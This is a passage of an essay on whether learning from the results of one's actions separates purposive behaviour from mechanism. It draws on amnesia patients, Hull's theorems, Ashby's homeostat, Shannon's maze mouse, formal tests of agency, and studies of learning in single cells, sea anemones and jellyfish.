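A motorcycle accident left K.C., a Canadian man, unable to remember events in his life, but he still knew that he had a past and a future, and that he could change only the future. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest percentile for living for present pleasure. Yet when the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, he paused for fifteen seconds and said that he didn't know. His mind was blank, and he compared the effort to looking for a chair in an empty room. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, argue that people have read too much into such remarks.

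Researchers also asked him to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later, with delays of up to ten years. His choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of people without amnesia. He did not demand far more than they did to wait, as would be expected if only the present mattered to him, nor did he take the larger sum however long the delay, as would be expected if time meant nothing to him. Three other patients also chose much as healthy people did.

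K.C. could not picture himself enjoying the money, but he could judge that it would be worth having. So even if purpose needs foresight, foreseeing a result does not have to mean imagining it. These results are weaker evidence about whether he could carry out a long plan, because choosing to wait takes only a moment, whereas saving for ten years requires remembering, or being reminded, that you are saving.

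### What the patients still have

According to Tolman, Perry required that learning show in later attempts. H.M.'s search for the dimes is a strong reason to reject this requirement. He was trying to find a coin on his last choice as much as on his first, although the results of the choices in between had no reliable effect on him.

A more cautious learning theorist can accept this and point to what H.M. had kept. He could still learn from results in other tasks, such as mirror drawing. He had also learned a great deal before his operation, including what a dime is, what it is worth and how to look underneath things. Like the jay that has lost the ability to learn, he could owe his present purposes to past learning. K.C. could likewise draw on decades of general knowledge about money and time. No patient with amnesia began life without memory, so these cases cannot show that a creature that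 had never retained anything would have purposes.

H.M. also had a few minutes of working memory, without which he would have forgotten about the dimes before he chose an object. In this task it mainly helped him remember what he was trying to do. It did not preserve the result of one choice until the same pair appeared again. The experimenters repeated the instructions before every block because he could not remember even the aim for long. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that in mirror drawing, too, somebody had to explain the task to him each time, however much his drawing had improved.

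His dependence on memory therefore supports Perry less than it first appears to. It suggests that a person needs to remember a goal while pursuing it, which is different from learning from how earlier attempts turned out.

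## Whether learning separates purposive behaviour from mechanism

In 1925 the American psychologist Albert Weiss used the example of a raindrop to suggest that purposive behaviour is not a special kind of process. A raindrop has no goal to remember, but nearly every drop that falls inland eventually reaches the sea. It may fall from leaf to leaf, reach the ground, and run into a brook and then a river, and one could call each stage a means to that end. Clark Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, quoted Weiss's conclusion that human behaviour is "merely a complication of the same factors". Hull took Weiss to mean that the raindrop's movement and human behaviour both come ultimately from electrons and protons, not that animals behave like water.

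Learning seems to be the difference between the drop and the cat. A drop that spends a week stuck in a hollow is no less likely to run into the same hollow the next time it falls as rain. A cat that bites the bars without getting out eventually does something else.

### Hull's derivation

Weiss's opponents included the physicist Arthur Eddington, who had implied that nobody could explain a rational, morally responsible person in terms of ether and electrons. Neither Eddington nor Weiss had tried to derive any behaviour from stated principles, which Hull, a psychologist at Yale, thought was the hard part. Hull therefore set out a small system in the style of geometry, with eighteen definitions, six postulates and thirteen theorems.

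The postulates mostly concern learning. One is close to Thorndike's law of effect. Another describes extinction, the weakening of a connection when nothing reinforcing, such as food, follows the act. Hull defined a "right" reaction as one that leads to reinforcement and a "wrong" one as one that leads to extinction. By this definition a raindrop cannot have a wrong reaction, because getting stuck does not weaken any tendency in it.

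With some invented numbers, his third, fourth and fifth theorems work like this:

1. A cat enters a box with a tendency of strength 10 to bite the bars and one of strength 6.5 to claw the loop. It acts on the stronger tendency, so it bites.
2. Each failed bite takes 2 from biting. It also takes 1 from clawing, because Hull thought that the effect of failure spreads to other acts.
3. After four bites, biting is down to 2 and clawing to 2.5. The cat now claws, although nothing in the box has changed.
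4. The door opens, which strengthens clawing. Biting recovers some of its strength while the cat does other things, so it may return for a while. But each round leaves biting slightly weaker and clawing slightly stronger, until the cat always claws first.

Hull considered the third step important because people had long thought such spontaneous variation inconceivable without consciousness. His sixth theorem is about giving up. Suppose a tendency needs a strength of at least 1 to produce any action. If clawing had started at 3, the failed bites would have weakened it below 1 before the cat stopped biting, and the cat would have given up without ever touching the loop. Nobody had yet tested this, so Hull thought it would be an especially good check on his postulates.

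On Hull's account, an animal that varies its efforts is already learning from results, because each failure leaves a trace that changes the next try. If Hull was right, the persistence that Tolman thought sufficient for purpose depends on memory within an episode. Hull's theorems show that extinction could produce this variation, but they do not rule out Tolman's alternative explanation that the cat moves on because it bumps into something new.

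Hull also distinguished seeking from striving. An animal seeks when it varies its acts under the influence of a drive such as hunger. It strives only when its acts are also directed by what Hull called a fractional anticipatory goal reaction. This is a small part of the final response, such as a slight chewing movement, that hunger comes to trigger before any food is present. The sensation it produces becomes a cue for whichever acts have led to food before. If one familiar route is blocked, the cue can set off another. Since an animal can acquire this reaction only by reaching the goal, a kitten in a puzzle box for the first time would be seeking a way out but not yet striving for one.

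Hull considered the unbroken chain from the electron to purposive behaviour only a working hypothesis until physicists could derive his postulates from the behaviour of particles, as he hoped they one day would. He thought the postulates looked physical, since they mention no consciousness, but he did not claim to have shown that all behaviour is physical. He said that none of his theorems extended to Eddington's morally responsible person, and offered them as an example of the work either side would have to do.

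Hull derived striving from learning, but he assumed learning rather than deriving it. Anyone who thinks that docility distinguishes a cat from a raindrop could therefore accept every theorem and still object that he had assumed the important difference. Hull suggested a shortcut in a footnote. If somebody built a machine from inorganic materials that obeyed his six postulates, it would have to behave as the theorems predicted, and this would show that such behaviour needs nothing non-physical.

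### Matter that carries its past

In *Mind and Matter* (1950), the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared a ticket machine with a ticket clerk. The machine reacts to a coin exactly as it did the first time, while the clerk learns to react faster and to slighter hints. He thought the most essential characteristic of mind was memory, in the broad sense of any influence of past experience on present reactions.

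Russell then pointed out that lifeless things have something similar. If you unroll a roll of paper, it rolls itself up again. A stream that runs only after heavy rain wears a channel, and later rain follows the same course. He wrote that if thinking is just a change in behaviour caused by earlier events, then the river bed thinks, though its thinking is rudimentary and it cannot be taught the multiplication table.

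He had given a similar example in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). Magnetised steel looks like any other steel but behaves differently because of what has happened to it. In the same book he considered whether living things might depend on their past in a stronger way, which he called "mnemic causation". Russell took this notion from the biologist Richard Semon, as Pincock explains in *Richard Semon and Russell's Analysis of Mind*. On the usual view, a burn changes a child's brain, and the changed brain makes the child avoid fire. In mnemic causation, the burn itself would be part of the immediate cause of the avoidance years later, without any lasting trace connecting the two.

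If mnemic causation existed, learning would sharply separate animals from ordinary mechanisms. It would also be an exception to the rule that past outcomes cannot affect a choice unless some trace of them reaches it. Russell thought it possible but not likely. As a working hypothesis, he preferred to suppose that experience affects behaviour only by changing the body. In that case, the change in a child who has learned to avoid fire differs from the change in magnetised steel, and came about differently, but the past affects the behaviour of both only through their present structure.

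The steel has not learned from results, because somebody magnetised it and nothing it did succeeded or failed. A river bed seems just as clear a case of change without learning from results, since water deepens whatever channel it runs through, much as Thorndike's law of exercise would strengthen a useless movement.

But suppose the stream divides between two gullies, one open to the sea and the other blocked by a bank of rock. Water in the blocked gully slows and drops its silt, so over the years that gully fills up, while the open one gets deeper and takes more of the flow. If the rock had blocked the open gully instead, the stream would have kept to the other one. This looks uncomfortably similar to the way a cat keeps clawing and gives up biting.

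Unlike the cat, the stream has nothing that makes reaching the sea count as a success. A gully that led to a low-lying swamp would deepen just as well. Only the continued flow of water preserves a channel, and that flow is hardly distinct from the use of the channel. The cat's urge to get out, which Perry calls its "higher propensity", makes the opening of the door a success, and that opening is a separate event from the clawing. The claim that purpose requires learning does not exclude the river unless it also requires something of this kind.

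### Machines that change when they fail

Some of the machines that Hull's footnote called for already existed. According to the historian Cordeschi, Hull had been thinking about such a machine since at least 1926, and first had one built after a chance meeting with a chemist, H. D. Baernstein. Their model reproduced many features of Pavlov's conditioned reflex. But Pavlovian conditioning does not depend on what the animal does, so a machine that copies it need not learn from the results of its own actions.

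Maze machines came closer. *1933 – Maze Learning Machine*, a page on early robots, shows a device by Thomas Ross with a feeler that followed the slots of a comb-shaped maze. According to *1937 – Maze Solver*, Hugh Bradner built a cart about a foot long that learned by trial and error.

The homeostat, which Ashby built in the 1940s, goes further than a thermostat because it changes its own rule. Time's *The Thinking Machine* compared it to four storage batteries set in a square, with a small magnet swinging over each. It worked as follows:

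1. When a magnet swings away from its central position, it sends currents to the other units and back to its own, and these currents push the magnets.
2. A rotary switch in each unit determines how strong some of these currents are and which way they push. The switch has 25 positions, whose values Ashby chose at random.
3. While a magnet stays near the centre, its switch does not move.
4. If the magnet goes beyond a set limit, its switch moves to the next position, and goes on moving every few seconds until the magnet stays within the limit.

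Four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, possible wirings, but one magnet is enough to show the principle. Suppose its limit is 10 degrees, it starts 4 degrees off centre, and the first switch position multiplies the error by 1.5 every second. After three seconds the error is 13.5 degrees, which is over the limit, so the switch moves. The second position multiplies the error by −1.5 every second, and after three seconds the magnet is about 46 degrees off on the other side. The switch moves again, and the third position halves the error every second. After three more seconds the error is under 6 degrees, within the limit, so the switch stays where it is.

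The torpedo with the miswired rudder also multiplied its error by 1.5 at each correction, but it kept doing so. The homeostat corrects the error and, when that fails, changes the way it corrects. Ashby showed this by reversing one of its connections by hand, so that a movement that had steadied the magnets now drove them apart. The switches began to move, and the machine settled into a wiring that worked with the connection reversed. He also trained it by pushing one magnet past its limit whenever another moved in a direction he didn't want. The second magnet soon stopped moving that way.

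In about 1950, Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a mechanical mouse that kept what it had learned from one run to the next. A magnet under the floor pulled the mouse around a maze of 25 squares, and electrical relays stored the direction in which it had last left each square. When the mouse hit a wall, it went back to the middle of the square and tried another direction. After it had found the target once, it could start from any square it had visited and reach the target without a mistake.

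Remembering the last exit from each square is enough to lead the mouse to the target, even though it also records exits into dead ends. If the mouse last left square A for square B, it must have left B later, unless B is the target. Each stored direction therefore leads either to the target or to a square the mouse left more recently, so the path cannot loop and must end at the target. Reaching the target does not strengthen anything, but only stops the mouse from replacing the directions that brought it there.

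By contrast, a machine that Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built in 1951 did strengthen connections. *1963 – Conditioned Cybernetic Machine* describes it as a network of 40 artificial neurons that simulated a rat in a maze and adjusted its connections according to its success. *A Machine Capable of Being Conditioned* says that earlier machines needed only one trial to learn an association, and that its own conditioned-reflex machine was meant to differ. Gradual improvement like cat 12's is therefore not essential to learning from results.

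The homeostat and the mouse both meet Perry's requirement that an act's result help explain the act. If the target had been elsewhere, the mouse would have kept different turns. Perry could object that Ashby and Shannon decided what counted as success, but he had said that how a mechanism arose is a separate question from how it works. To be consistent, he would have to say either that these machines behave purposively or that learning from results is not enough for purpose. McDougall's account supports the second answer, since neither machine foresees or feels anything.

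### Whether purpose needs its own kind of explanation

Shannon could explain every turn his mouse made by its magnets, motors and relays. Someone who concludes that the mouse has no purpose might think that nothing purely physical can have one, a view Perry and Tolman both rejected. Or that person might think that a thing has no purpose if we can fully explain its behaviour without mentioning a goal.

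The philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised Rosenblueth and colleagues) defended a version of this second view in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). In his account, to explain behaviour by a purpose is to say that it occurs because the goal requires it. Such an explanation relies on a law that says, roughly, that if reaching goal *G* in the present situation requires act *B*, *B* occurs. The law refers to a fact about the present situation, that *B* would lead to *G*, so the future does not cause the behaviour. An observer can test the law by changing which act the goal requires.

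Macfarlane's rats, which learned a maze by swimming and then waded through it, show why explaining behaviour by its goals is attractive. Their movements changed, but both the old and the new ones would get them to the food. A theory that connects particular stimuli with particular movements needs a new connection for each such case, and theorists usually add it only after an experiment has raised a problem. Taylor thought that theories like Hull's had this weakness, and that the simplest laws of animal behaviour might be laws about goals.

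Taylor also thought that whether an animal really has purposes depends on the most basic laws governing its behaviour. If deeper laws that don't involve goals explain everything it does, the law about goals is only a convenient summary. He thought scientists would have to investigate whether such deeper laws exist.

The best reply is that a goal's requirements can affect an animal only through its body. The fact that the left-hand path leads to food can't affect a rat unless the rat can see or smell the food, or has some trace of having found it there. Once we have described that trace and how it moves the rat's legs, the requirement itself explains nothing more. Shannon's mouse fits Taylor's law perfectly in a maze it has learned, and we know that its relays are the reason.

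This reply shows that a law about goals can be true of a machine, but the law is still useful. The relays explain why the mouse turned left this time. To work out what it would have done with the target in another corner, one would have to trace the relays again, whereas the rule "it goes the way that last led to the target" covers every maze it has learned. The two explanations are compatible, and one like the rule is enough to meet Perry's demand.

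Taylor's stricter view implies that a complete physical account of the brain would show that nobody had ever crossed a room in order to open a window. It seems more natural to say that such an account would explain how people act for the sake of ends. His law also fits a practised cat better than a new one, because of all the things a kitten does during its first ten minutes in box A, only the last is required to get out.

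### Agents and devices

Several researchers have tried to distinguish purposive behaviour from mechanism by calculation. They usually call systems that pursue goals "agents".

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. They compared two descriptions of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an "agent" does whatever best serves some goal, with occasional mistakes. If *A* is the probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, *D* is its probability under the device descriptions, and the two were equally likely beforehand, then

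*P(agent) = A/(A + D)*

They tested this with a triangle moving on a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. As an agent, it was heading for one of the balloons. Their figures imply these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
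| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The long route to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's behaviour because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. A thermostat is a borderline case because "turn on the heating when it is cold" is about as simple a description as "keep the room near the set temperature". Orseau and colleagues thought that one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, was much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its enormous list of internal numbers, even though the network only reacts to the position on the board.

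This test does not require learning, since the network can count as an agent even if it never changes. That puts the test closer to Tolman than to Perry. But it tends to underrate trial and error. A kitten that claws at everything in turn would probably score more like the triangle that moved at random than like the one that went to a balloon, even though most of us would say the kitten is trying to get somewhere.

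### What would happen if the act had a different effect

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. They objected that Orseau's test considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Such a rock stops the water as well as anything an agent could have chosen, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to make a profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

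Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and on the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7*

If the mouse chooses left, its chance is 30%. Now suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 25% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Choosing left now gives it a 70% chance. If the mouse switches to left after enough runs to discover this, it had been choosing right because of where that choice led.

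Kenton and colleagues also showed how to find out what the mouse wants. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. This test is roughly like outcome devaluation, but applied to position instead of food pellets.

The test is very close to Perry's requirement that the result be the independent variable. Both require that a different effect would have produced a different act. The thermostat fails both because it would go on switching on a heater that cooled the room. Hershberger's chicks also fail both, because they kept chasing a bowl that moved away from them. The homeostat passes both, as Ashby showed when he reversed its connection.

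They come apart because Perry wanted past results to explain the act, while Kenton and colleagues ask only what the system would do.

| Case | Would adapt if its acts had different effects | Past results explain the act |
|---|---|---|
| Kitten on its first try in the box | Yes, over later visits | No |
| Cat 12 on its last visit | Yes | Yes |
| Jay that can no longer learn | No | Yes |
| H.M. looking for dimes | Only if somebody told him | No |
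| Ordinary thermostat | No | No |

By this test, the kitten therefore has a purpose from the beginning, which is a clear advantage over Perry's test. The disadvantage is that the injured jay loses its purpose when it loses the ability to learn. Kenton and colleagues accept the same consequence for a program whose training has finished. They say the training process is an agent, but the fixed program it produces generally is not. Butlin counts the fixed program as an agent because of how it acquired its rule.

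H.M.'s case shows that adapting does not always mean learning from one's own results. Kenton and colleagues point out that people can be told that their actions now have different consequences. H.M. could not work out where the dimes were from his wins and losses, but if an experimenter had told him that a dime was under the toy boat, he would presumably have picked the boat. The test therefore supports the claim that an agent must be sensitive in some way to what its acts bring about, which is weaker than Perry's claim.

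Kenton and colleagues also let an observer treat the process that created a system as part of that system. If the heater had cooled the room and the thermostat's designers had known this, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its designers together pass the test. By the same reasoning, a migrating bird and natural selection together would pass too. Perry would have refused to combine the bird with natural selection, because he wanted to know what was true of the bird itself.

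### Whether the answer depends on how one looks

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their test depend on which variables the observer includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from four conditions that an agent has to meet, and argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each one:

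1. **It has a boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
2. **It is the source of its own actions.** Whether it is depends on which causes we include.
3. **It has a goal.** We can describe anything as having one. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
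4. **It adapts.** A program with a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs. We can call that adapting, or we can say that the program never changes because its rule stays the same.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame. They describe the choices as arbitrary and leave open how to pick a good frame. They present the argument as purely philosophical, without a formal proof. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

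The fourth condition bears directly on learning. A thermostat adapts every time the weather turns cold if any change of output counts as adapting, but it never adapts if only a change of rule counts. Whether something adapts also depends on how long an episode is. If the forgetful kitten gives up on a bar that has just failed to move, it has adapted to the result of the last episode when each try is a separate episode, but it never adapts when each episode is a whole visit.

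Some answers are still better than others. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform, but once we have chosen, there is a right answer. Similarly, whether the kitten's results on Monday change what it does on Tuesday is a question of fact. But Abel and colleagues give us reason to doubt that the facts alone could show that what the kitten does on Tuesday matters more than what it does in the next minute. Perry and Tolman could agree about everything the kitten does and still disagree about which matters more.

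*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to approaches like these, including Kenton's, for a different reason: predicting a system by treating it as an agent does not reveal the mechanism that produces its behaviour. The objection is stronger against Orseau's test, which uses only observed movements, than against Kenton's, which requires an experimenter to intervene and see what changes. But even knowing the mechanism may not settle whether a system's behaviour is purposive. Ashby knew how every part of his homeostat worked, but we cannot tell from that whether it was trying to keep its magnets steady.

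## Learning as a sign of mind

Long before Perry used learning to separate purpose from mechanism, naturalists used it as evidence that an animal had a mind.

### Romanes's criterion

George Romanes, a British naturalist and friend of Darwin, wanted a test for mind that would work for any animal. *Romanes on the Psychological Criteria for Mind*, an extract from his book *Animal Intelligence* (not Thorndike's book of the same title), begins with rivers and winds, which nobody thinks have minds because they are not alive and always do the same thing in the same circumstances. Living things are harder to judge, because a movement can look purposive and protect the body without any consciousness. If a man's back is broken, for example, his feet will still jerk away when tickled, though he feels nothing.

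As a test for mind, Romanes proposed asking whether an organism makes new adjustments, or changes old ones, "in accordance with the results of its own individual experience". A reflex depends on inherited machinery that fixes which movement follows which stimulus. He thought heredity could not have provided in advance for changes to that machinery during one animal's life. He therefore concluded that an animal that changes its responses through experience must have more than reflexes.

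This argument shows that Lloyd Morgan's chick did not inherit its refusal of orange peel, but it leaves open whether the chick inherited a mechanism for making such changes. Lloyd Morgan himself treated both instincts and the ability to learn as inherited, comparing instincts to bank drafts that an heir can use for one purpose only and the ability to learn to a legacy the heir can spend on whatever comes up. If the ability to learn can be inherited, a learned response could be as mechanical as a reflex. Ashby's homeostat, which rewires itself when its magnets swing too far, is a mechanism of roughly this kind. Romanes could exclude the homeostat because he required a living organism, and he deliberately left open whether mental adjustments are mechanical too. But then he was assuming that in living things this kind of change comes with consciousness, and his point about heredity does not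 support that assumption.

### A moth, a crab and an octopus

In *Comparative Physiology of the Brain and Comparative Psychology*, the physiologist Jacques Loeb (1900) was even more suspicious of apparent purpose. He argued that a moth flies into a flame because light stimulates its sense organs, which act through its nerves on its wing muscles. Plants, which have no nerves, turn towards light under the same conditions. Loeb added that an embryo's growth can be better suited to its result than any conscious act, yet we do not explain it by consciousness.

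Loeb treated associative memory as the sign of mind. By this he meant the mechanism by which a stimulus produces both its own usual effects and those of other stimuli that once acted at nearly the same time. Pavlov's dogs, for example, responded to a bell as they did to food. Loeb thought that any animal that can learn has associative memory, and that infusoria (single-celled creatures such as *Paramecium*), jellyfish, sea anemones and worms have no trace of it. He didn't find it strange that it appeared suddenly in evolution, since a gas also turns to liquid suddenly when one condition changes.

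Loeb called consciousness "only a metaphysical term" for phenomena that associative memory determines. If that is all the word means, an animal that learns by association is conscious by definition. A test for learning would then not show whether the animal feels anything, which is what most people wanted to find out from it.

The German physiologist Albrecht Bethe tested whether shore crabs learn from experience. He placed a crab in a tank with a small octopus in the darkest corner. The crab made for the dark, as shore crabs do, and the octopus seized it. Bethe rescued the crab, waited a few minutes and put it back, and it made for the dark again. After repeating this five times with one crab and six with another, he concluded that crabs have no psychic life. He thought ants and bees were reflex machines as well.

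### Yerkes's objections

Robert Yerkes, a psychologist at Harvard, replied to both men in 1905 in *Animal Psychology and Criteria of the Psychic*. He accepted learning as one sign of mind among several but objected to making it the only one.

He thought that some capacity for modification probably belongs to all protoplasm, the living material of cells. If so, we cannot use learning alone to identify which creatures are conscious, unless we already assume that all living matter is. Loeb needed a point in evolution before which animals could not learn, but Yerkes did not believe anyone had found an organism that could not learn, and he put the burden of proof on those who said such an organism existed.

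Against Bethe, he argued that a crab that has learned nothing in five trials might learn in ten. He asked "who is to fix the number of chances" the animal gets. By his figures, a crayfish may need a hundred or more experiences to learn what a frog learns in twenty, a dog in five and a person perhaps in one. Suppose a crab has a 2% chance of learning at each trial. The chance that it learns nothing in five trials is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Even after a hundred trials, there is a 13% chance that it has learned nothing. Each failed trial makes it more likely that the crab cannot learn, but no number of them proves it.

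Yerkes's most useful objection was that how an animal learns matters more than whether it does. Loeb had treated all learning as associative, but Yerkes thought association was one of several kinds. He wanted researchers to identify the different ways animals benefit from experience and to treat each as a sign of a different grade of consciousness. If he had to choose a single measure, he would choose how fast an animal learns.

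He listed six signs, roughly in order of increasing importance:

1. the general form of the body
2. the presence of a nervous system
3. specialisation within that system
4. discrimination, or reacting differently to different stimuli
5. docility, or modifiable reactions
6. initiative, or variable reactions

Yerkes took the word "docility" from the philosopher Josiah Royce, and it was already part of this debate when Perry applied it to purpose. When Yerkes applied the list to a sea anemone, he found little evidence of mind in its body or nerves. The anemone could discriminate between stimuli, which suggested the lowest grade of consciousness. No one had seen a sea anemone learn, but the question hadn't been studied carefully, and he predicted that a proper study would probably show learning by association.

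Yerkes wrote that the ability to learn is common to all animals and that it is a sign of a low grade of consciousness. Together these claims imply that every animal is conscious to some degree, which is close to the assumption he had said would make the test pointless. He could reply that he wanted only practical certainty, since he wrote that a naturalist asks whether a sign works, while a logician asks whether a conclusion must be true. But it is hard to check whether a sign of consciousness works when we cannot observe the consciousness separately.

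### Lloyd Morgan's defence

Lloyd Morgan thought that profiting by experience was probably the safest available test of mind. If a chick pecked at everything small for its whole life, he argued, we could not tell whether it felt anything. But if it came to take some things eagerly and leave others alone, we could reasonably infer that the results of taking them were pleasant or unpleasant.

On his account, the experience that came from the result, such as the taste of the morsel, guides the chick's later behaviour. Seeing the morsel and feeling its own neck move would not be enough. He called consciousness that guides behaviour in this way "effective". An animal might also have sentience that accompanies its movements without affecting its later behaviour, but he admitted that we could not detect it.

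Lloyd Morgan considered the reply that the chick is an unconscious automaton. A mechanism that makes a chick spit out meal soaked in quinine is easy to imagine, but a chick that has tasted the meal may shake its head and wipe its bill at the mere sight of it. To explain this, the sceptic has to suppose a purely physical association that imitates the conscious associations we know in ourselves. Lloyd Morgan found it harder to believe in so many delicate associations of this sort than to believe that the chick is conscious.

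That was a fair judgement about chicks, which have brains somewhat like ours, but it assumes that physical association without consciousness is far-fetched. Lloyd Morgan believed that effective consciousness needs a nervous system in which the centres of control are separate from the centres they control. If a creature with no nerves could associate one thing with another, he would have to give up either that belief or the test.

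### What single cells can learn

*Stentor* is a single-celled, trumpet-shaped pond creature that anchors itself by its narrow end. In the early 1900s the zoologist Herbert Jennings irritated *Stentor roeseli* repeatedly and described a regular series of reactions. The cell bent away, changed the beating of the tiny hairs round its mouth, contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Jennings thought this was trial and error beginning to turn into intelligence, but he added, in words Yerkes quotes, that the intelligence "lasts for only very short periods". The successful reaction did not seem to persist as it does in higher animals.

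Researchers later dismissed this work because an attempt to repeat it had failed. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, point out that the attempt had used a different species of *Stentor*. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena tested the original species by squirting tiny plastic beads at it. They found the order of responses Jennings had described, though individual cells often skipped steps. After contracting, a cell was about equally likely to contract again or detach, however many times it had already contracted. At those odds, a cell that contracts does so twice on average before detaching, and one in eight contracts at least four times.

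So the cell does not seem to count its failures at this stage. It persists with varied effort, much like Tolman's cat, and may retain nothing from earlier tries except how far it has got through the series. This is good evidence that it has memory within an episode, but no evidence that it remembers anything from one episode to the next.

A related species, *Stentor coeruleus*, retains the effects of past stimulation for longer. It contracts when somebody taps its dish, and gradually stops doing so if the taps continue. It will still contract at a harder tap or a flash of light, so it is not just exhausted. In 1969 D. C. Wood found that the response returns after a rest but fades faster when the taps resume. Researchers have since confirmed this in 1,200 cells, giving each 60 taps, a rest of one to five hours and then 60 more.

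*Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), by Deepa Rajan, Wallace Marshall and colleagues, reports that *Stentor* habituated faster when given drugs that stop a cell from making new proteins. Such drugs have the opposite effect in animals. Levi Gadye, in *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, suggests that the blocked cells may have had more energy to attach chemical tags to their existing proteins. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) concludes that learning may be a fundamental feature of life, as Yerkes more or less suspected in 1905.

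Habituation is not associative memory in Loeb's sense, though, because it involves only one stimulus. In the 1950s Beatrice Gelber tried to show association in *Paramecium*, which eats bacteria. She repeatedly lowered a wire into the culture for 15 seconds, coating it with bacteria every third time. Afterwards, more cells clung to a clean wire than before. Cells that had met only a bare wire did not show this change.

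Gelber's critics thought that bacteria left in the water had attracted the cells. Others repeated her result, then found that it disappeared if they stirred the dish hard after training, as expected if leftover food was responsible. Gershman and colleagues, who find Gelber's case convincing, suggest that stirring spread the food everywhere and so broke the connection between food and wire. Vigorous stirring may also simply disturb a *Paramecium*. I think Gelber's case is reasonable, but the stirring experiment doesn't settle the matter because it fits both her critics' explanation and that of Gershman and colleagues.

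Gershman's laboratory has since tested *Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the researchers gave each dish a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. After about ten pairs the cells were contracting at the weak tap, but this response faded with further pairs. The initial increase suggests that the weak tap had become a signal for the strong one, and the later decline looks like habituation. Confirming the association requires comparing these cells with others that get the same taps unpaired, since strong taps might make a cell more likely to contract even without the pairing.

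Neither of these experiments shows learning from results, because the experimenters delivered the food and the taps whatever the cells did. The best candidate is an older experiment in which *Paramecium* got faster at escaping from a narrow tube by swimming downwards. Gershman and colleagues describe how Hinkle and Wood tried the same thing with *Stentor* in 1994 and moved the exit to the top. The cells still came to swim downwards more often. They failed Perry's own test, because their behaviour changed in the same way whether swimming up or down let them out.

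Some recent findings make Romanes's distinction between heredity and individual experience less clear. The News International's *Bacteria can remember without brain, new study finds* (2026) describes *E. coli* that had lived through periods of plentiful and scarce food and then adapted to new food far faster than bacteria from a stable environment, although both were now in identical conditions. Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* adds that such memories can last across generations, so a bacterium may respond to events that happened before it existed. A slime mould can also pass on a learned response by fusing with another, according to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, so it is hard to say whose individual experience the response reflects.

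### Anemones, jellyfish and worms

Yerkes's prediction about sea anemones came true in 2023. Gaëlle Botton-Amiot, Simon Sprecher and a colleague repeatedly exposed starlet sea anemones to a light and an electric shock together. The anemones began to contract in response to the light alone, while those in the comparison groups did not. Anemones have a net of nerves but no brain, and Loeb had said that they and their relatives had no associative memory.

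Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues reported the same year on a box jellyfish about the size of a fingernail, which hunts among mangrove roots and has to avoid bumping into them. They put it in a round tank with pale grey bars on the wall. These look like distant roots, so at first the jellyfish kept swimming into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes it was staying about 50% further from the wall, hitting it half as often, and turning away in time four times as often.

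This looks like learning from results, since the bumps came from the jellyfish's own swimming. The researchers then removed one of the small structures that carry its eyes and showed it moving bars. The structure did not respond until they paired the bars with weak electric pulses that imitated a bump, after which it began to send the signals that make a jellyfish turn. But the isolated structure could not swim, so the pulses could not have been results of anything it did. Association between bars and bumps may also be enough to explain what the whole jellyfish learned. Researchers could test this by giving some jellyfish the same bumps at the same moments as others, regardless of how the first group swam.

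| Creature | What changed | Kind of learning it supports |
|---|---|---|
| *Stentor coeruleus*, repeated taps | Stopped contracting | Habituation |
| *Stentor coeruleus*, paired taps | Contracted at the weak tap, for a while | Association |
| *Paramecium* with Gelber's wire | Clung to a clean wire | Association, disputed |
| Starlet sea anemone | Contracted at a light | Association |
| Box jellyfish | Turned away from pale bars sooner | Association, perhaps learning from results |

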